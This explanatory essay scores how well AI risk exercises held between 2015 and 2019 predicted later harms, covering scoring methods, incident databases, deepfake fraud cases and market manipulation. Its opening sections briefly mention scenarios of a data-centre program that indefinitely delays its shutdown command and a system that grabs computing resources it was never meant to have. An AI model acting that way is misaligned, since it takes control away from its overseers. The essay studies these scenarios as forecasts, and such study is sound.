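# How well did the AI risk exercises of 2015–2019 predict what happened?

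## The exercises and what each set out to do

An AI risk exercise is an organised attempt to anticipate the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Organisers gather people who know the technology, or people who would have to deal with its misuse, and ask them what could go wrong, how badly and sometimes by when. The exercises borrow from military war games, corporate scenario planning and surveys of experts. Universities, research institutes and an army institute in the United States and Britain ran many of them between 2015 and 2019. Machine learning, in which programs improve at a task by finding patterns in data, had just begun to match people at recognising images and to beat them at the board game Go.

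Participants wrote about forged video, malware that chooses its own targets, drones that use facial recognition to find their targets, and a data-centre program that indefinitely delays the command to shut it down. Some participants gave dates, several of which had passed by December 2026, so those scenarios can be checked against what happened. But the organisers did not all set the same task, and a score for foresight means little unless we know what each group was trying to do.

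### Seven exercises

The founders of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, plan to assemble a panel of experts about every five years for at least a century. The first panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), looks back fifteen years and ahead fifteen years.

Three workshops followed in the first half of 2017. Oxford hosted "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" on 19 and 20 February, which led a year later to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Four days after that meeting ended, another group met at Arizona State University for "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes". In May, the university hosted Threatcasting West, which it ran with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) reported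 the results. At the last workshop, in London in February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL) asked police, officials, companies and academics to rank the crimes that AI might make possible.

Two exercises involved no meeting. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues sent a survey to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, two technology investors, included short lists of predictions for the next twelve months in the 2018 and 2019 editions of their annual State of AI Report.

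| Exercise | Organiser | Date | Participants | Method | Horizon | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 panel | Standing committee based at Stanford | Autumn 2015 to September 2016 | 17 panel members | Online discussion, two meetings, joint drafting | 2030 | Report on eight areas of city life |
| Survey of AI researchers | Katja Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 respondents | Questionnaire | None fixed; respondents gave their own dates | Paper with dates and probabilities for milestones |
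| Malicious Use | Three institutes at Oxford and Cambridge | Workshop February 2017, report February 2018 | 36 people on the workshop list; 26 authors | Talks and small groups, then a year of research and drafting | Five years, to about February 2023 | Report with scenarios and recommendations |
| Arizona workshop | Eric Horvitz, Jaan Tallinn, Lawrence Krauss | 24–26 February 2017 | 29 participants, 9 observers | Red teams against blue teams on six topics | 5 to 25 years | 20-page handout, written beforehand |
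| Threatcasting West | Arizona State University and Army Cyber Institute | May 2017 | 47 | Expert talks, then stories by small groups | 2027 | Report and raw workbooks; 22 imagined futures |
| AI and future crime | UCL's Dawes Centre | February 2019 | 31 delegates | Ranking in small groups | 15 years, to about 2034 | Ranked list of 18 kinds of crime |
| State of AI forecasts | Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth | 2018 and 2019 | The two authors | Authors' own judgement | 12 months each time | Lists of predictions |

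### What the organisers asked for

The first AI100 panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* by Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the standing committee and the panel. The committee had expected several years of preparation, but shortened the schedule because public interest in AI rose so fast. As a result, the panel was less varied in field and geography than its organisers wished, and it considered only life in a typical North American city, leaving out military uses. Within those limits it covered eight areas, from transport to entertainment, and gave benefits at least as much room as harms. The standing committee expected later readers to check the work, and wrote in the preface that it hoped the report would be "useful for both its failures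 and successes in accurately predicting" where AI would go.

The Arizona organisers asked for nearly the reverse. Horvitz, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft, had designed AI100. Tallinn co-founded Skype, and Krauss, a physicist, directed the university's Origins Project, which ran the event. According to a Bloomberg story that TechCentral carried on 2 March 2017, Tallinn and Elon Musk paid for the workshop, and participants were asked to submit, as homework, a realistic worst case set five to 25 years ahead. The organisers then chose among the entries. The University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop* reports that they picked one by the computer scientist Michael Wellman about stock-market manipulation.

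The handout, the Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), has six topics:

- manipulation of financial markets
- propaganda and forged identity
- military systems and accidental war
- cyberattack
- a system that grabs computing resources its engineers never meant it to have
- the slow loss of human control over decisions

For each topic, a red team looked for ways to make the outcome more damaging, longer-lasting or harder to stop, while a blue team looked for ways to prevent or soften it. The schedule allowed 85 minutes per topic, including 45 minutes of open discussion. Because the organisers had asked for worst cases, it would not reflect very badly on the contributors if many of the outcomes in this document never happened.

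Participants at Threatcasting West, who included soldiers, West Point cadets, Secret Service staff, academics and people from industry, wrote fiction about the future. Johnson and colleagues describe each future as a story about a person in a place doing a thing. In one, a Nigerian mother whose baby has died discovers that the AI doctors everyone trusts are much worse than people believe. In another, American researchers think they are building a system to end climate change but are actually building a weapons factory for their hosts. The groups used the stories for planning. They worked backwards from 2027 to decide what could be done in the meantime, and named events that would show a threat was getting closer.

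Brundage and colleagues set the narrowest scope. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. That excludes accidents. It also excludes mass unemployment, races between developers who cut corners on safety, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast, although they call such threats "real, important, and urgent". It would be unfair to count these as things they failed to foresee, since they named several of them and chose to leave them out.

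The London organisers set a wider scope in one respect: they told delegates to count an act as a crime even if no law yet forbade it, on the assumption that laws would adapt. Delegates ranked the crimes by concern, using measures such as harm to victims and difficulty of prevention, but the ranking included no dates or probabilities. A high rank means that delegates thought a crime was worth worrying about, not necessarily that they thought it was likely by 2034.

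The survey and the State of AI lists are the only two of the seven exercises built around dated predictions, so they are the easiest to score. They are also the least informative about harm, because the survey's questions were mainly about when machines would be able to do certain tasks, and many of Benaich and Hogarth's predictions were about research, business and politics.

### Scenarios, forecasts and horizons

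A scenario describes something that could happen, usually without a probability. A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a certain date, with or without a probability. If that date passes without the event, the forecast was wrong, but a scenario isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen, since it only claimed that the event was possible.

Brundage and colleagues introduce their scenarios with the warning that these are "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so scoring them as predictions misreads their purpose. They say that some scenarios might prove technically impossible within five years, and that others might be possible but never happen. They add that people will invent malicious uses that the report does not foresee.

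The exercises do not divide neatly into scenarios and forecasts, so it makes sense to mark each statement separately. The Malicious Use report has a subtitle that begins with "Forecasting", and outside its scenarios it predicts, without giving numbers, that attacks will become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace unless adequate defences appear. The AI100 panel wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace", but gave no date. The Origins Project handout mixes the two forms most freely. It includes an invented history, running to 2050, of a medical adviser called "AI-consult", and also predicts that by 2030 anyone will probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that reads as if a close friend of the recipient had written it.

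An exercise's horizon is the last date its forecasts were meant to cover. The horizons of the two State of AI lists ended long before December 2026, in mid-2019 and mid-2020. The Malicious Use horizon ended in about February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the history of widely available text and image generators falls outside it. The paper covers technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, so its limit applies more to what AI could do than to when criminals would start using it. Threatcasting West's horizon, 2027, is weeks away. AI100's is 2030, and the London delegates' is about 2034. Arizona's window runs from 2022 to 2042, although some statements in the handout have earlier dates. For these later horizons, a predicted event that has not happened does not yet count as a miss.

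### Which documents qualify

The core set consists of documents that are public, come from exercises held between 2015 and 2019, and make claims about harm or timing. The date range applies to the exercises because publication sometimes came later. The London results appeared in a journal in 2020, and the Arizona handout, written in 2017, became public much later.

This rule excludes classified war games, companies' internal reviews, and anything people said in private and never wrote down. The last exclusion is a real loss for Oxford, where participants met under the Chatham House rule and could not report who had said what. Books and essays by individuals do not qualify either, however influential, and the 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that led to AI100 came too early. These gaps probably skew the record. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the most reason to keep their exercises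 secret, so the public record probably understates how much thought has gone into weapons. The organisers of all seven exercises worked in the United States or Britain.

The core set of seven exercises leaves out some other public texts. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley published "Cybersecurity Futures" scenarios, first for 2020 and later for 2025. The AI Now Institute in New York issued yearly reports with a strong focus on bias, labour and accountability. Bollier (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, wrote up a roundtable at the Aspen Institute, and The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation* came out of a project on the oversight of AI and robotics. A harm that the seven exercises omitted may therefore have been predicted elsewhere, most obviously in AI Now's reports, and "omission" means only that the seven did not describe it.

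### The Arizona handout

The Arizona document needs more caution than the others because it records what went into the discussion, not what came out. *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop* (Krauss, 2017) is an email sent to participants on 20 February and signed by all three organisers. In it, they thank participants for their write-ups and explain that they had combined these with other material, including their own reflections, into six areas. The participants had not yet debated any of this material. Krauss told Bloomberg that the Origins Project planned to make materials from the closed sessions public, but most of what outsiders can learn about the debate comes from short accounts. John Launchbury, an office director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said that the blue team had not fared well against the cyberattack scenario. Cambridge's Centre for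 the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported that the workshop had pointed to new regulation for automated finance and healthcare. Neither account shows which of the document's claims the participants would have endorsed by the end of the workshop.

The handout became public in January 2026, when the Justice Department released more than three million pages from its files on the crimes of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. In the released copy of the email, Krauss forwards it with its attachments to Epstein, which would explain why workshop papers are in those files. The official copy of the handout is number EFTA00287327 in Data Set 9. The searchable text is a third party's machine transcription and contains errors such as "Sin" for Apple's assistant Siri. The department warns that the release may include fake documents, because it contains everything that members of the public sent to the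 FBI.

There is good reason to think this one is genuine. A second copy of the Origins Project handout bears a House Oversight Committee number and has matching team lists. It is probably among the 20,000 pages from Epstein's estate that the committee announced in *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents* (2025). The contents also fit reports from 2017, years before either release. Bloomberg described Wellman's market scenario and the cyberattack session under the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, and CSER noted that two of its researchers had chaired sessions, which matches the handout's team lists.

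### The same people in several rooms

Those two researchers, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been at the Oxford workshop earlier the same week, as had Miles Brundage, Dario Amodei and Tallinn. The Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop* (2017) lists 29 participants in Arizona, besides observers and absent contributors, and the Oxford list has 36. The overlap of five is small but important, because it included people with leading roles in both exercises. Brundage and Avin chaired the Oxford meeting and led the writing of the Malicious Use report, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Amodei also co-wrote. In Arizona, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired two of the six topics and contributed text to three.

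The exercises overlapped in other ways. Horvitz sat on AI100's standing committee while helping to organise the Arizona workshop. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State, took part in that workshop and in Threatcasting West. Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans helped to write both the survey paper and the Malicious Use report. The London delegates, mostly British and many of them from policing and government, were more independent of the other exercises, although the organisers' account of the workshop cites the Malicious Use report as a useful overview of the subject.

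Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The Oxford and Arizona texts both warn of cloned voices and of software that finds security holes by itself, but they are closer to a single source than to two independent ones.

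## How to turn a scenario into claims and check them

To check one of these documents, the checker first lists every statement it makes about the future, before looking at outcomes. People who already know which sentences came true tend to notice those and skip the rest. The checker then splits each statement into claims of one type, because a single sentence can combine a prediction about technology, a guess about criminals and a worry about society. Next, the checker decides what evidence would settle each claim and marks the claim at two dates. Finally, a second person marks the same claims without seeing the first set of marks.

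The Arizona handout is a good test case because one passage contains both a dated prediction about email and a vague fear about the whole internet.

### From a passage to four claims

The Origins Project handout listed four things that machine learning was expected to produce: audio or video of anyone saying anything, text that seems to come from a particular person, viruses that learn new ways to attack, and software that finds security holes. The prediction about an email that seems to come from a close friend falls under the second. The handout also argued that such tools could make attacks much cheaper and open them to more people. It predicted that these attacks would succeed much more often than the spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) of 2017. It also warned of a possible collapse of trust, "in extreme cases perhaps even rendering useful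 mass communication on the internet untenable".

The dates also need sorting out, because the contributors use three time horizons: several decades for the list as a whole, 2030 for the email, and the next 15 years, or until early 2032, for the combined capabilities. They also say that people already had trouble trusting what they received online, and elsewhere they mention a recent demonstration of phishing on Twitter that used machine learning. These statements describe 2017, so they should be listed separately from the predictions.

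The choice of whose predictions to check can also bias the result. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a project in which Arb Research examined the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were a good choice partly because they had not become famous just for being right. Extracting every statement, including the dull ones, guards against the same bias in choosing which statements to check.

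The next step is to split the statements into four types: capability (AI can do something), use (someone will use it that way), scale (this use will be common) and consequence (it will have a stated effect). Writers easily move from one type to another within a sentence, and a single mark for the whole sentence then hides which part held up. For example, one forecast in the State of AI Report covered both a backlash against data centres in the United States and its effect on the 2026 elections. Opposition did become a campaign issue, but the graders gave the forecast only a partial mark because of the claim about the elections.

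| Claim in the Arizona handout | Evidence that would settle it | Horizon | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: anyone can produce an email that reads as if a close friend wrote it | A cheap tool that does this for an untrained user who supplies samples of the friend's messages | 2030 | Happened, years early |
| Use: attackers send generated messages to deceive people | A specific operation that police, a court, a developer or a security company has described | Early 2032 | Happened, early |
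| Scale: many more people can attack, at much lower cost and with much higher success rates | Cases from many countries, plus a measured success rate | Early 2032 | Happened in part |
| Consequence: useful mass communication online becomes untenable | Banks, employers and public bodies give up open email and messaging because recipients cannot trust it | Early 2032 | Still open; not reached |

### Deciding what would count

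No published study has scored this passage, so the verdicts in the table are judgements that each depend on how one reads a few words. On a strict reading of "close friend", people who know the friend well would have to be unable to tell the imitation from the friend's own messages in a blind test, and only an experiment could show that. The table uses a looser reading, which requires a message that an unsuspecting recipient would accept as genuine. ChatGPT met most of that requirement in November 2022, when it could write a fluent letter in whatever style a user asked for. Later models can imitate a particular person from a few pasted messages.

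Levermore (2023) had to make a choice of this kind when he scored the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. He counted a task only if someone had publicly done it. He notes that this test is strict, because a laboratory may be able to do a task without having tried, or may have done it in private. He judged that 10 of 32 tasks had been done, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, which is wide for fairly concrete tasks.

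It helps to write down what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, records in advance what evidence would reverse each grade. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. For the Arizona consequence claim, one large bank abandoning email would not change the verdict, but a general move away from email would.

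Each claim gets one of four verdicts: happened, happened in part, did not happen by the horizon, or still open. "Happened in part" needs a stated reason, so that it isn't used for every claim that is hard to judge. The claim about scale gets this verdict because the cases come from many countries and include phishing in languages with as few speakers as Hungarian, but no general figure shows that success rates are "much higher" than in 2017.

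### Marking at two dates, and by two people

Each claim gets two marks, one at the end of the period it covers and one at December 2026. The first tests timing and the second tests direction, so they can differ sharply. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded the prediction a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The State of AI Report keeps the original mark because a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing. That seems right for a forecast with a deadline, though the prediction would still have been useful to someone making plans in 2018.

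If a scenario has many dated quantities, a checker can instead compare the speed of real progress with the speed it predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for the group's own scenario, AI 2027, and estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted speed. The Arizona handout has too few numbers for that.

The second marker is there to show how much of a result depends on the first. Raw agreement flatters people, because two markers will often agree by luck. Kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

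kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people mark 100 claims as "happened" or "did not happen" and agree on 80. If each marks 70 as having happened, they would agree on 58% of the claims by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For ratings on an ordered scale, weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones.

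Experts can do worse than that even when they read identical material. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, or "fair" on the usual scale. Their agreement on each incident's level of risk under the European Union's AI Act was 0.56, or "moderate". Ten incidents is a small sample, but the low agreement on severity is a bad sign for consequence claims, which nearly always depend on how serious something was. The Arizona verdicts above come from a single marker and have no agreement figure, so the "in part" especially is open to dispute.

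### Adding up the marks

For forecasts with probabilities, the standard measure is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of claims, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone in Arizona had assigned probabilities to three claims about December 2026: 70% that anyone could produce the friend's email, 40% that criminals would be using such text, and 10% that mass communication would have become untenable. The first two happened and the third did not.

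| Claim | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing email | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Criminal use | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Communication untenable | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.46, and dividing by three gives about 0.15. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and random guesses between 0% and 100% average 0.33. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. If the forecaster had given 90% to the collapse of communication, the score would have risen to 0.42. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) lists the Brier score among the "proper" scoring rules, under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. Researchers usually adjust the score for the difficulty of the questions, because easy questions can give anyone a good score.

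The real contributors gave no such numbers. They wrote "likely" for the email and "perhaps" for the collapse. If a checker turns those words into percentages, the score depends as much on the conversion as on the forecast. The email claim adds 0.16 to the total before averaging if "likely" means 60%, but 0.01 if it means 90%. A checker can't use the formula on a scenario that gives no indication of probability.

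The hit rate, the share of claims that came true, is a cruder measure for such documents. It can change considerably if claims that partly came true get half a point. Of ten predictions in the 2025 State of AI Report, the graders counted two hits, five partials and three misses. The hit rate is 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half credit, and both figures are fair. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for every verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials.

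Neither number means much without a baseline. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong baseline for predictions of unusual events, because someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without telling anyone anything useful. A better baseline is what a sensible person would have predicted at the time by assuming that present trends would continue. In February 2017, that person would have expected text generators to improve gradually, criminals to keep phishing with whatever tools were available, and email to remain usable. Those predictions were about right on use and, so far, on consequence. The Arizona contributors did better than this baseline mainly on capability.

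Checkers can also make baselines by altering the forecasts themselves. Levermore, who gave the 2016 survey a Brier score of 0.21, also scored it as if the respondents had expected every milestone 1.5 times later or sooner, and with the dates shuffled randomly among the milestones. All of these versions scored worse, which suggests that the respondents knew something about both the general pace and the order of events.

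### Finding out what happened

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025. People who collect cases of AI harm define them differently, so the choice of collection affects whether a claim is judged correct.

The AI Incident Database is the most carefully curated of the large incident databases, because human editors decide what goes in. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions for inclusion: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. The system does not count as a cause if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Editors normally leave out forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and errors that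 nobody acted on. A case counts as a near miss if a bank clerk stops a victim of voice cloning from sending money, but usually not if a robot's own safety system stops the robot in time. Editors add later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing record. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

In September 2024 the database held just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1828. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, but totals for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

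The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection with almost no human sorting. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the entries come from news stories and that language models classify each event as an "incident", in which AI led to harm, or a "hazard", in which it plausibly could. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor recorded 435 entries in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

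Much of the difference comes from the hazards. The entries for 5 December include Samsung's plan to show a humanoid robot, a speech by the head of MI6, and a warning about human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, who helped to organise the Arizona workshop. Anyone who used the monitor's total as evidence that the Arizona fears had come true would be counting an organiser's later warning as an outcome. The software also makes mistakes. On 4 December it listed what looks like a single fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, and it has labelled an anonymous, unverified story about layoffs an OECD "incident". Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries.

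A third collection, AIAAIC, includes controversies as well as incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) drew 2,034 records from it for May 2023 to June 2026.

Press attention shapes all three. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be over-represented. An editor's curiosity can also affect what gets recorded. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports about an election in Kosovo led him to work back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 records that the database gained between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which reflects his reading more than events there. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) notes that physical harm is easier to spot than other kinds. A crash is therefore more likely to enter the record than a slow change in what people believe.

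Undetected use is a worse problem for the email claim. As imitations of a friend's emails improve, people will recognise fewer of them as fake, so a small number of recorded cases could mean either that criminals rarely use the technique or that they rarely get caught. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) point out more generally in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* that some harms go unreported and others unnoticed. People now also make the opposite error, wrongly calling genuine recordings fake.

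Another problem is that nobody has a good count of uses across all the AI systems in the database. Incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell. Each record also counts as one incident, whatever its size. One covers a Taiwanese romance scam in which, prosecutors say, a ring with voice-cloning software took at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people. Another covers scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get a vet's fee out of a couple in Florida.

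Police and fraud statistics are better for measuring scale, because agencies count complaints and losses that journalists never cover. But agencies generally sort cases by type of fraud, and victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. Any estimate of a country's losses to AI therefore needs to be checked for what it includes. The OECD monitor, for example, lists annual losses of up to 57.8 billion reais from AI-driven fraud in Brazil as a single incident.

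Developers can see what offenders typed into their models, which the police usually cannot. Threat reports from companies such as OpenAI and Google are therefore among the best evidence for use claims, since one well-documented operation can be enough to confirm such a claim. They are weak evidence for scale, because each company chooses which cases to publish and sees only its own service, not the models that people run on their own machines.

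### How the marking goes wrong

Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it was. In 2026 the email claim looks too obvious to deserve credit. Comparing it with what informed people thought at the time helps correct for this. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to write a high-school essay good enough for high marks within seven years, and a 90% chance within fifteen. "Likely by 2030" was therefore close to expert opinion, not a lucky guess or a platitude. The bias also makes people judge forecasters too harshly for what they missed, because a harm that everyone now knows about seems like one that any competent panel should have listed.

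Vague wording can also lead a marker to count a prediction as fulfilled when it wasn't. The Arizona contributors imagined methods that would alter Wikipedia articles so that supporters of different parties saw different versions. This has not happened. A generous marker could call the prediction fulfilled because chatbots now summarise Wikipedia differently for different users, but that stretches a claim about deliberate political manipulation to cover an ordinary product. Writing down in advance what evidence would count helps prevent this. If the marker has to reword the claim to fit events, it did not happen as stated.

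A checker could count the Taiwanese case as four correct predictions for the Arizona handout and four more for the Malicious Use report, because it proves that voice cloning works, that criminals use it, that one ring reached thousands of victims and that the losses were large. But the first two claims are not independent, since criminals could not use voice cloning if it didn't work, and one ring cannot show that a practice is common. It is safer to use an event to settle only the most specific claim it fits, and to require separate evidence for scale.

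The last mistake is to count a claim as a miss before its horizon arrives. The claim about mass communication, for example, can't be marked wrong before early 2032. But leaving open claims out of the count inflates the hit rate. A prediction that something will happen can come true at any time but can fail only when its horizon arrives, so the claims that settle early are nearly all hits. In December 2026, the settled Arizona claims alone would give two full hits, one partial hit and no misses. A fair hit rate for an exercise with years left to run has to come with the number of claims still open and the rate that would result if they all failed.

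## Impersonation, fraud and propaganda

The friend's email was one of several predictions about deception. The Arizona contributors, the Malicious Use report and the London delegates all expected AI to help people impersonate others, steal money and spread propaganda. Their predictions about the technology and the crime held up well. They may have overstated the effect on elections, though that criticism fits the Arizona handout better than the Malicious Use report, which hedged. Small effects on elections are also very hard to measure.

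### What they expected

Most of the predictions about fraud rest on one argument, which Brundage and colleagues set out most clearly. A fraudster in 2018 had to choose between reaching many people and persuading a few. Generic phishing costs almost nothing to send to a million people, but hardly anyone falls for it. Spear phishing, in which the attacker studies one victim and poses as a friend or colleague, works much better but takes skilled labour. If a program could do the research and the writing, the attacker would no longer have to choose. More people could then carry out such attacks, and they could be less selective about their victims and might not need to speak the victims' language.

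Brundage and colleagues derived several specific uses from this. Attackers would generate emails and websites tailored to each victim, in the writing style of the victim's real contacts. Chatbots would win people's trust through longer conversations and "perhaps eventually" pass as somebody else in a video chat. The political uses included realistic fake videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks, personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts, and software that picks out influential people to bribe or mislead. They also included large volumes of machine-generated noise that make real information harder to find, and platforms that use their feeds to steer behaviour.

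The London delegates imagined a criminal posing as an elderly person's child on a video call and asking for money. They also imagined criminals using cloned voices to get into secure systems, and phishing software that varies its wording to learn what works. They thought that convincing impersonations were already possible in 2019 if they followed a fixed script, and that interactive ones would come later.

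The Arizona contributors made the largest claims about consequences. In the Origins Project handout, they called it inevitable that synthetic audio and video would become "completely indistinguishable from the real thing", and they listed "No consensus reality" as a key point. They described systems that would follow people across their devices, infer their psychology and feed them persuasive messages in a planned sequence. They said leaders might come to depend on such systems to win and hold power, and might end up believing their own propaganda.

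### Fraud

In January 2024 scammers posing as the chief financial officer of Arup, a London-based design firm, emailed an employee in its Hong Kong office. They invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions, and on the call he saw what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. He then sent the scammers HK$200 million, or $25.6 million, in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024).

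According to the police account in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the scammers had made the video in advance from public clips of the executive. The employee never interacted with anyone on the call. The scammers gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and carried on by instant message. The London delegates had considered this kind of fixed-script impersonation possible five years earlier, so the best-known deepfake fraud does not confirm their prediction about interactive impersonation. In a second case, in May 2024, a trading company's employee spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with a "fake boss" and lost the firm almost HK$4 million. Police believe that the scammers again played altered footage.

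Better evidence of live impersonation comes from job interviews. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes online applicants whose lip movements do not quite match their voices and whose coughs and sneezes are out of sync with the video. The FBI attributes this to voice spoofing or possibly voice deepfakes. The applicants generally seem to want access to the employer's computer network, which is close to the use the London delegates imagined for cloned voices.

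The 2025 edition was the first to report losses from AI-related scams (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The last column below shows AI-related losses as a share of all reported losses for that kind of crime.

| Kind of crime, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
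| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints, including other kinds | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and add fake videos of celebrities and chief executives endorsing the scheme. Brundage and colleagues predicted this mechanism, although their main example was phishing.

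Two smaller details of the predictions have also appeared in practice. Lawal and Jones's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* summarises a British workshop of March 2025 at which participants discussed how romance scammers use language models. The scammers use automatic translation to run several conversations at once in different languages, as *Malicious Use* had suggested they might. They also test different phrasings, which is a manual version of the self-improving phishing that the London delegates had predicted.

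The prediction about families was less accurate, at least in dollars. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. The London delegates thought individuals would be the easiest targets for fraud by impersonation. They may well be, but thieves can take much more from a company. The 135 AI-related business email cases cost an average of about $224,000 each.

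All of these figures could be too low or too high. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise that AI was involved. But a complaint counts as AI-related if it contains AI-related information, so the figures could include people who bought a fake AI trading program from a fraudster who used no AI. The phishing row also understates the harm phishing causes, because phishing is often the first step in another crime. The Arup fraud began with a phishing email, but in these statistics the loss would most naturally count as business email compromise. The figures also cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend.

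Some other figures deserve more suspicion. The Hong Kong legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found that deepfake scams in the city rose tenfold in the first quarter of 2024. The Government replied that police had received reports of three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting in 2023. Police also knew of 21 fake clips of officials and celebrities online, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

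The predictions about fraud were also early enough to be useful. In 2019, criminals took about €220,000 from a British energy company using what its insurer believed was a cloned voice. By September 2022, a Hong Kong gang was using face-swapping software to apply for loans in other people's names. Both cases fall within the five years that the Malicious Use report covered. The predictions therefore earn high marks for capability and criminal use, but only a partial mark for scale, because people who reported losses to the FBI in 2025 linked about 4% of those losses to AI.

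### Market manipulation

Michael Wellman's scenario for the Arizona workshop was about programs that deceive other programs. Financial markets are almost entirely electronic, and trading algorithms base their decisions partly on the orders that others place. A manipulator can exploit this by "spoofing", or placing orders they intend to cancel, so that other traders misjudge demand. People were already doing this in 2017. The handout's contributors argued that AI could make such attacks faster and larger, and that a system that adapts might keep escaping detection. At worst, it could subvert "the essential economic functions of global capital markets".

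Two later developments come close to this. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. The second is the investment club scam, in which organisers usually talk members into buying a thinly traded share and then sell their own holdings at the inflated price. The FBI reports that some clubs use AI-generated videos and voices to draw people in. People who complained to the FBI lost about $160 million to such scams, with or without AI, in 2025.

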